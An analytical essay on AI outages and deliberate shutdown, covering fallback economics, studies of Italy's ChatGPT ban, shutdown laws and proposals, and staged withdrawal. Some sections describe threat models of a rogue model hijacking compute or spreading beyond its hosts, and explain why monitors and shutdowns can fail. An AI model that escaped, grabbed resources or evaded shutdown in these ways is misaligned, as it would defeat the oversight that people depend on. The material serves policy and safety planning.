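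The model then fails for four hours, and the desk has no fallback. All 600 questions an hour go to the staff, and the queue grows by 450 an hour to 1,800. If the staff answer in order, a customer who writes just before the model returns waits 12 hours. Once the model is back, the staff again receive 120 new questions an hour, which leaves them time for only 30 from the queue, so they need 60 hours to clear it.

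With staff capacity c, an outage of T hours and a share m of questions that the model normally answers, the queue B and the recovery time R are

B = (λ − c)T

R = B / (c − (1 − m)λ)

Recovery time depends heavily on how much of the work the model does. Each desk below gets 600 questions an hour and has 25% more staff than it normally needs.

| Share the model answers | Staff capacity per hour | Queue after four hours | Time to clear it |
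|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 375 | 900 | 12 hours |
| 80 per cent | 150 | 1,800 | 60 hours |
| 90 per cent | 75 | 2,100 | 140 hours |

A company that raises the model's share from 50 to 90 per cent and cuts its staff to match therefore takes almost twelve times as long to recover from the same outage.

The desk could avoid much of this delay by sending the queue back to the model once the model is back online. The model can answer 1,440 of the 1,800 questions, and the staff need 12 hours for the remaining 360. Sorting the questions during the outage would be better still, for example with a form on which customers choose a category. The staff could then answer all the difficult questions as they arrive and leave only easy ones for the model. Customers with easy questions would still wait up to four hours, but the staff would have no backlog afterwards.

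Some customers may also write again while they wait. If 30 per cent of the 1,800 do, the queue grows to 2,340 and takes 78 hours to clear. An answer about tonight's delivery is useless by morning. Some customers also have customers of their own. A hotel may be waiting for a booking company to confirm a payment while a guest waits at the reception desk. The guest has no contract with the booking company or its AI provider, and cannot know that a model is involved.

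### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The effects of an outage are hard to measure because an outage usually affects everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT made a comparison possible. The country's data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until late that month, while neighbouring countries kept their access.

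In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in activity among Italian users with changes among users in Austria and France, over 8,000 people in all. For Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and was back to normal over the next three. Italians also searched more for VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides a user's address. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost the time setting up these workarounds.

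This is weak evidence for a large effect. Releases are rare (on average, 2.4 per cent of users made one each day). Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did the output of users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days on either side of the ban. They find no significant effect on overall output, but Italian users' daily chance of closing an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) fell by 0.45 percentage points, nearly a third of its average. Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's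 mistakes, or the chatbot may have distracted them. The measure of experience is rough, since it depends only on whether a user opened the account before 2017.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, think four days is too short, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Beginners' productivity depended on access the most, which looks like the opposite of the earlier result. Both results could be right if beginners do well for a few days and then get stuck on a problem they can't solve alone. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, the beginners' gain was already shrinking by the end of the first week.

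Investors seem to have expected more harm than the programmers' records show. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, report that shares in Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. But share prices reflect guesses about the future, and nobody knew at first how long the ban would last.

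Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is a weak guide to a modern outage because it removed only one product and came before people depended on agents. Claude, GitHub Copilot and Google's Bard stayed available in Italy. Most programmers who lost ChatGPT lost a place to ask questions, but they were still writing most of their code themselves.

### Trading and coding during real outages

Stock markets record activity by the second, so economists can compare trading during an outage with ordinary trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, estimates that trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its average level during outages. The fall did not begin until about 30 minutes into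 an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies with news that day, and larger among institutional investors than among private ones.

Private investors depended on ChatGPT too. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), their trades began to match AI readings of company information soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped matching them during its outages. Short sellers had traded in line with such readings for years before ChatGPT existed, so they presumably had their own tools.

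The best recent evidence comes from Wu, whose data run to October 2026 and so cover the period of coding agents. Wu studied people who run trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when each trading program is released and when it trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing new programs fell to 67 per cent of its usual level (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 92). It was at 66 per cent two days later and seemed to rebound the day after that. Some of the drop therefore came after the models were working again, probably because the outage had interrupted work on programs that were two days from release. Over the four days the loss was about 15 per cent, though the interval only just excludes zero.

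The same people released other kinds of contract at the normal rate, and the result did not change after allowing for cloud outages on the same day. Bots already in operation also kept trading. Arbitrage, in which a bot profits from price differences, ran at 99 per cent of its normal rate during outages. These bots have to act within milliseconds, and a hosted language model takes seconds to reply, so their owners use AI to write the bots but not to run them.

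Two of Wu's results fit the pattern less well. On Base, a second network, operators created fewer contracts during OpenAI's outages, but the hourly number of new trading programs did not fall when Wu counted all vendors' outages together. Liquidations, in which bots sell the collateral of borrowers whose loans have become too risky, ran at about a quarter to a half of their normal rate during outages. Wu does not explain the low rate. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outage began.

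Support staff show a similar difference between using AI to prepare and using it on the spot. Wu cites Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who found that support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months still worked faster during its outages, apparently because they had learned from it. Their paper first circulated in 2023, when the assistant made suggestions and a person answered the customer. Staff who have learned good answers can cope without suggestions, but fifteen of them can't answer 600 questions an hour.

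### What outages cost

Most published cost figures describe data centres or clouds, and none of those below separates out the loss from an AI model being unavailable. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, asked more than 800 operators about outages in 2025. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five above $1 million. Half had had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. A year later, Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) also found that outages were becoming less common but more expensive. Donnellan and colleagues say that dedicated AI data centres are too new and too varied to be a focus yet.

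Estimates for Amazon's outage of October 2025 differ partly because they measure different things. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports Parametrix's estimate of $500 million to $650 million in losses to US companies. Parametrix sells cloud monitoring and insurance, so it benefits when customers worry about outages. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million, according to Claims Journal (2025). Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025) adds that the outage disrupted about 70,000 organisations, so the average insured loss would be about $540 to $8,300 per organisation.

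Insured losses omit much of what an outage costs. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* notes that policies typically have a waiting period before they cover business lost through a supplier's failure. If the support desk's policy had an eight-hour waiting period and counted only the time the model was down, it would pay nothing for a four-hour outage, even if the backlog took 60 hours to clear. Answering 1,800 questions takes 180 hours of work, or $5,400 in extra wages at $30 an hour. The company loses far more from customers who leave, and it may never trace their leaving to the outage.

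The largest headline figure for the cost of downtime, $600 billion, comes from Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), which the software company Splunk co-produced from a survey of 2,000 executives. It is also the least relevant figure here, because it covers downtime from cybersecurity incidents and does not measure the cost of AI outages.

### Fallbacks, and when they fail

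Few companies seem to know whether they could manage without their main AI vendor. Bain's *Resilience by Design* cites a 2026 survey of more than 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs. In the survey, 74 per cent said that losing their main AI vendor would disrupt operations. Among those who had tried to migrate to another vendor, 58 per cent said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. A migration is permanent and usually larger than a failover, but both involve many of the same differences between models.

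The backup company Keepit surveyed 301 people who make IT decisions in six countries. CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026) reports that 94 per cent were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32 per cent tested their plans monthly. These plans mostly deal with recovering lost data. Neither survey measured what matters here, which is how many firms had moved live work to a backup model.

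A fallback can be worth having even if it is much worse than the main model. The table shows four options for the support desk described earlier, using invented success rates.

| Fallback | Share of questions it answers | Queue after four hours | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,800 | 60 hours |
| A page of standard answers | 30 per cent | 1,080 | 36 hours |
| A small local model | 50 per cent | 600 | 20 hours |
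| Another company's model | 75 per cent | None | None |

The backup can answer a smaller share of questions than the main model's 80 per cent. At 75 per cent, it passes 150 questions an hour to the staff, which is the most they can answer.

A second provider comes closest to replacing the original. *AI dependency in practice* (Rowe, 2026) describes switching from Claude to Gemini during intermittent outages in March 2026. The work got done, but the switch was disruptive. A program that switches also needs instructions that suit the second model, permission to send it customers' data, and a usage limit high enough for the full load. The switch fails if both providers share a site, if the gateway between them is faulty, or if too many other customers switch at the same time.

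In HostingAdvice's *AI Became Mission-Critical Fast; Now It Needs Redundancy to Survive*, Mike Campbell, who runs the resilience company Fusion Risk Management, says that most businesses' AI still can't fail over. He also says that Fusion's cost of supporting several platforms fell by about 99 per cent in six months because AI now translates between them. That is one seller's account of its own costs, and Zapier's respondents had a harder time. Even if translation is cheaper, somebody still has to check that the second model gives acceptable answers.

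A local model runs on the company's own machines from weights that anyone can download. It keeps working when the provider, its cloud or the edge network fails, and nobody can withdraw it by closing an account. A support desk needs only modest hardware. If an answer averages 500 tokens, 600 questions an hour require about 83 tokens a second, which one server with a few accelerators can supply for a medium-sized model. Five hundred programmers, each with a coding agent that produces 50 tokens a second, need 25,000 tokens a second, and few companies would keep that much equipment idle. A local model also fails if the tools it must use are in the cloud that has gone down. If the company instead runs the model on rented machines in the same region as everything else, an outage in that region will take down the model too.

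Simpler software means standard answers, search, fixed rules or a contact form with a reply the next day. It's cheap and predictable, but it can't handle unusual requests and goes out of date if nobody maintains it. Wu's trading bots suggest a more ambitious version: a company uses a model to write an ordinary program in advance, then runs the program without the model. An outage then delays improvements to the program but doesn't interrupt the daily work. This suits tasks with clear rules, such as sorting invoices by supplier, much better than open conversation.

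People can handle the unusual requests, but there are rarely enough people to handle every request. To answer all 600 questions an hour, the desk would need 60 people on duty, four times its normal staff. An outside call centre might supply the other 45, unless its other clients lost the same model and called first. The replacements also need accounts, access to customers' records and some recent practice, which nobody may have if a model has done the job alone for two years.

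Financial firms have legal duties to prepare for outages, but the main rules don't set a number of providers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for firms since January 2025, requires tested exit plans for outside computing services that support critical or important functions. Firms must also assess how far they depend on a single supplier. The act allows a multi-supplier strategy but doesn't require one. In the UK, banks and insurers must decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and since March 2025 they must be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects exit plans for important outsourcing. HostingAdvice reports that UK regulators don't accept a bank strategy of waiting for a single cloud provider to recover. These rules apply to the service customers receive, so even a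 short outage can put a firm in breach. If a UK bank ran the support desk and had set its limit for answering customers at eight hours, the four-hour outage would exceed that limit because the last customers in the queue would wait twelve hours.

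## Deliberate shutdown: rules, proposals and precedents

A UK bank that has promised to answer customers within eight hours must do so whether its AI system broke down or was switched off deliberately. A single fault in a shared login service can cut off every user of a hosted model, but a complete deliberate shutdown is harder because it has to reach every copy of the model, including copies that other companies run.

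### Who can stop a hosted model

Suppose a developer runs a model on three clouds (A, B and C) behind one edge network, and last year published the weights of an older version.

| Who acts | What they can stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own engines on all three clouds, and any customer's account | Copies that a partner runs, and the published weights |
| Cloud A | The machines it owns | The copies on B and C |
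| The edge network | Users' access through that network | The engines, and any agents already at work on them |
| A court | Whatever the parties to the case control | Copies held by anyone outside the case or beyond the court's jurisdiction |
| A government | Companies and buildings on its territory, and its own agencies' use | Copies abroad |

If cloud A switches off its machines without telling the developer, the load balancer will treat this as an ordinary outage and move the users to B and C. The developer can shut down more of the system than anyone else, but it too depends on its partners. Microsoft, for example, rents out OpenAI's models through its own Azure service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend in *Deployment corrections* that developers contractually require any partner that has the weights to carry out a withdrawal.

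A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, but it may not know which model runs on them. O'Brien and colleagues want cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent, say, more than 1,000 chips for three months, and want the police to have a direct line to each company. Investigators would still have to trace a harmful model to the company hosting it.

A government can block access to an AI system more easily than it can stop the machines running it, but blocking has less effect. Italy's 2023 ban kept people in Italy off ChatGPT, while the service kept running for everyone else. None of the parties in the table can recall model weights that have already been published.

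### A shutdown duty that California rejected

The most explicit attempt to write a shutdown duty into law was *SB 1047*, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", defined as stopping the model's training, along with every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

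The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown but left them most of the decision about when to do so. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer had to set out in advance the conditions under which it would carry one out. The bill set no time limit for "promptly", and its definition of a full shutdown did not limit how many hosts a model could use.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the companies that own large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. Each site would then have had two ways to stop training, one through the developer and one through the host.

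Critics worried most about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer had to be able to shut it down. The words "controlled by the developer" largely met this objection, because they exempted copies of released weights that other people run. As a result, a developer could complete a "full" shutdown while thousands of copies kept running.

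Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His first objection has some force for shutdown, because a small model that controls a warehouse may be more dangerous to leave running, or to stop suddenly, than a huge one that summarises meetings.

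### What current laws require

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The committee version would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The California State Assembly stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted law more generally requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to stop a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

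SB 53 gives companies' own promises some legal force, because a large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes. Such promises can include withdrawing a model. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic said that if it couldn't make a deployed model safe enough even with interim measures, it would replace the model with a less capable one. If the problem was weak security, it would delete the weights. The framework set no time limit for completing a withdrawal. Anthropic has since revised it, and a developer can weaken such a promise by publishing a new version.

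The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets the person in charge halt them in a safe state (Article 14). If a provider learns that such a system breaks the rules, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20).

Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

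For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from being made available on the market, and recall as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. If the Commission asked only for a withdrawal, existing customers might keep their access. Even a recall covers only the EU market, so the same engines could keep serving users in Brazil. The Act doesn't specify how many sites a model may run on, or how quickly it has to stop on all of them.

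### Britain's proposed emergency powers

British politicians have proposed going further, through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A Labour MP's clause, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, in a security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says the powers were aimed at a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

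An order to switch off a whole data centre would stop the AI system but also cut off any hospitals and shops whose records are held there. An order to switch off only the AI system would spare the other tenants, but somebody would have to know which machines it runs on. Neither order would stop a model that serves British users from Virginia. According to ITPro's headline, a kill switch also leaves British firms as reliant on foreign technology as before.

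The UK government has moved more cautiously. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that in August 2026 it sought powers to order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable and remove that supplier's products. Ministers could issue these orders without publicly naming the supplier. The powers are adapted from those Britain used against Huawei's equipment in its 5G networks. Such an order goes to the customer, so the product keeps running for everyone else. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were also considering a power to limit who can use AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

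On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was planning how to respond if AI agents cause serious harm, and considering how the bill could cover loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced no shutdown power. A week later the government tabled a clause that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refuse.

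Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures predate the clause, so they can't show its effect, but they suggest that a country without a leading developer of its own may get models later if it adopts strong emergency powers.

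### Staged withdrawal

*Deployment corrections*, which comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats shutdown as the last of five kinds of restriction:

1. Restrict users, by blocking some accounts or by admitting only an approved list.
2. Limit how often people or programs can call the model.
3. Remove abilities, for example by filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can consider or reducing its autonomy.
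4. Prohibit some uses, such as high-stakes applications or outside tools.
5. Shut the model down, which can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power, destroying the weights, or barring its return until an independent review approves it.

Operators can combine these measures. If a user finds a way to extract the design of a dangerous pathogen from the current model, the developer might keep that model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous one. The developer would agree on fallbacks with those customers beforehand, and every contract would give it the right to restrict the model.

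The scheme depends on the developer or another upstream company controlling access to the model. It could therefore work with any number of facilities, but not with weights that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues say that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

One of their hypothetical cases shows how the timing might work. At 1 a.m. an instance of a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power, and about 15 per cent of answers become nonsense. An automatic limit suspends the service for most customers once 3 per cent of responses count as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. staff have concluded that somebody hacked the requests, but don't yet know that the model did it. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of security orders a full shutdown, as the company's written plan allows.

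In this case, people see only a tenth of the bad answers, because programs receive the rest. If the 3 per cent limit applies to all responses, complaints can reach at most 1.5 per cent, half the limit, when 15 per cent of answers are bad. The share of bad answers rises to 30 per cent over the next hour, and complaints can reach the limit only then, if everyone who sees a bad answer reports it. A service that mainly feeds agents would need a trigger that doesn't depend on people noticing bad answers.

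The approved customers also keep receiving bad answers until 5 a.m., so the partial stop has not contained the fault. In another of the paper's cases, a company decides against keeping access open for approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. Staged withdrawal therefore works better against misuse by identifiable people than when the model itself is the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should have authority to order a stop, but describe some precedents. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord that halts it. An independent board can recommend whether a paused drug trial should resume. A company could combine the two by letting many people stop a model and requiring outside approval to restart it.

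### Stopping a model that has spread

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what might be left if a model escaped its hosts. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes a rogue AI spread across the world that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The number of facilities is then unknown, and some of them may be ordinary people's computers. He examines three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly by itself:

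- A nuclear explosion high above the ground would create an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.
- A worldwide internet shutdown would cut the copies off from each other and from their victims.
- A specialised "tool AI" would act against the rogue one.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises the conclusion that none of the three is reliable and all could do enormous collateral damage. An electromagnetic pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet's distributed design makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences. Disconnection also leaves the machines running, so a copy with its own power supply could resume contact when the network returned. A program able to hunt another across the internet would need access to many machines that belong to other people, and such access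 is much of what makes the rogue AI dangerous.

These options aren't a plan for stopping today's hosted services. Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a system confined to data centres would be technically fairly simple to shut down. For one that has spread to personal computers, they list some of the same extreme measures as RAND, along with cutting off parts of the electrical grid, and say it is unclear whether any would work. RAND's assessment therefore mainly supports keeping the weights where somebody can find them. Extra declared hosts make a shutdown slower and less certain, and it can become impossible if even one copy is undeclared.

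### Building the means for a halt

MIRI researchers think AI may cause human extinction and want governments to be able to halt its development worldwide. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous projects everywhere.

Barnett and colleagues divide the necessary powers into restricting training, restricting inference (running a trained model) and restricting post-training (adjusting a model further after its main training). Stopping a hosted service that already exists requires restricting inference, because a ban on new training leaves the current model running. Authorities would have to know where the chips are, so the paper's measures include tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and gathering computing power into a small number of registered sites. The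 paper also suggests identity checks at cloud companies and online banks, to make it harder for an escaped system to rent machines or earn money.

Concentrating chips in fewer sites makes a halt easier but outages worse. If the policy left a developer with two equal sites instead of ten, the spare capacity it needed to survive losing one would rise from 11 per cent of peak load to 100 per cent. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including a large expansion of government authority over AI and a delay to some of AI's benefits.

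In a later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

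The treaty sets no maximum number of facilities. Its limit on unmonitored clusters suits its main purpose of restricting frontier training, which takes thousands of chips, but is less suited to stopping a model that already exists. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on thirteen H100s, so a legal, unmonitored cluster could run a full copy. Someone would first have to obtain the weights, which is why Barnett and colleagues also list protection against theft among their measures.

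Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of secrets during inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept this because they think the alternative could kill everyone. A reader who thinks extinction is far less likely could agree with everything they say about inspection and still reject the treaty. That reader might still want the chip registry, because it would also help the authorities trace machines rented by ordinary criminals.

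### The argument from dependence

All these schemes assume that somebody will order the shutdown, which may become harder as more services rely on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. Shutting down a model that supports hospitals and payment systems could lead to deaths, and the company would face pressure from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to leave it running. The company would also lose business to less careful competitors if it went ahead.

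The usual reply is that staged restrictions and fallbacks make a stop cheaper. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent and C its cost. Stopping is worthwhile if

pH > C

so the order should go out once p exceeds C/H. Suppose the harm would be $10 billion and a full stop costs $500 million. The company should then stop the model if it thinks the danger at least 5 per cent likely. If good fallbacks reduce the cost to $100 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A partial restriction that costs $20 million and prevents 80 per cent of the harm is worth imposing at only 0.25 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

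However, the partial restriction weakens the case for a full stop. Once it is in place, a full stop prevents only the remaining $2 billion of harm and costs another $480 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 24 per cent. Between 5 and 24 per cent, a company without the partial option would stop the model completely, while a company with it would leave the model partly running. That is the right decision if the restriction prevents 80 per cent of the harm. If it prevents only 20 per cent, the threshold for a full stop should be 6 per cent, and the company will wait too long. Fallbacks avoid this problem because they reduce the extra cost of a full stop to $80 million and the threshold to 4 per cent.

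The reply is therefore strongest where customers have working fallbacks, and few seem to have tested theirs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that customers may not build adequate fallbacks even when a contract requires them. In some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, they think it could be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback. They also suggest that developers pool the losses from a withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, but this would not help with the hospital's losses.

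Greater reliability can increase the damage a deliberate shutdown does. If a support desk's model fails every month, its staff stay practiced at working without it. If better redundancy reduces failures to one every ten years, the desk may let its backup lapse and be less prepared for a shutdown.

### Retirements and ordered withdrawals

Companies stop models routinely when they replace them, which gives some evidence about how much notice users need.

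| Withdrawal | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Two weeks | Some users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead |
| Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic's API, January 2026 | Six months | Customers had time to test a newer model |
| Claude from US federal agencies, February 2026 | None for most agencies, six months for some | Agencies changed suppliers, and Anthropic sued |

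The two GPT-4o cases suggest that notice and alternatives matter more than the shutdown itself. Users' attachment to the chatbot was enough to reverse the first withdrawal, although newer models could do the same work. At the second withdrawal, OpenAI said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and programs could still reach it through the API.

Retiring a model is a mild form of shutdown. The developer picks the date, keeps a successor running on the same machines and usually keeps the old weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A retirement shows that customers can switch models with enough notice, but it is little evidence of how fast the developer could stop everything at once.

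On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. The Defense Department, where Claude had been the first frontier model on classified networks, had six months to comply. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the order on 26 March.

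The order stopped no machines, and Claude kept running for everyone else, but it is direct evidence on the argument from dependence. The government gave the order despite the disruption, but allowed a long delay where the model was hardest to replace. An order issued because of a dangerous fault couldn't allow six months, and the most dependent users would then have the least time to prepare. A second host for Claude would not have helped the agencies under the order, because the order named the company.

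### Drills

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies train staff to carry out their response plans, but no AI company seems to have published a drill in which it stopped a model on every host and confirmed the result. The closest evidence comes from Facebook and Google. Facebook runs drills that empty one data centre while the others keep working. In a real outage, Google used a "red button" to disable a faulty function across its cloud within about 40 minutes of the start, but the function was not an AI model.

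RAND's *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on exercises in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. They practised deciding how to respond, but did not have to carry out a shutdown by finding servers or cutting off customers.

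As a modest but useful first drill, a developer could retire an old model on all its clouds at a set hour, time how long each cloud takes to shut it down, and then check power draw or network traffic for copies still running. The developer has to switch the model off anyway, and its customers have already left. The drill would replace an assumed chance of success at each site with a measured one.
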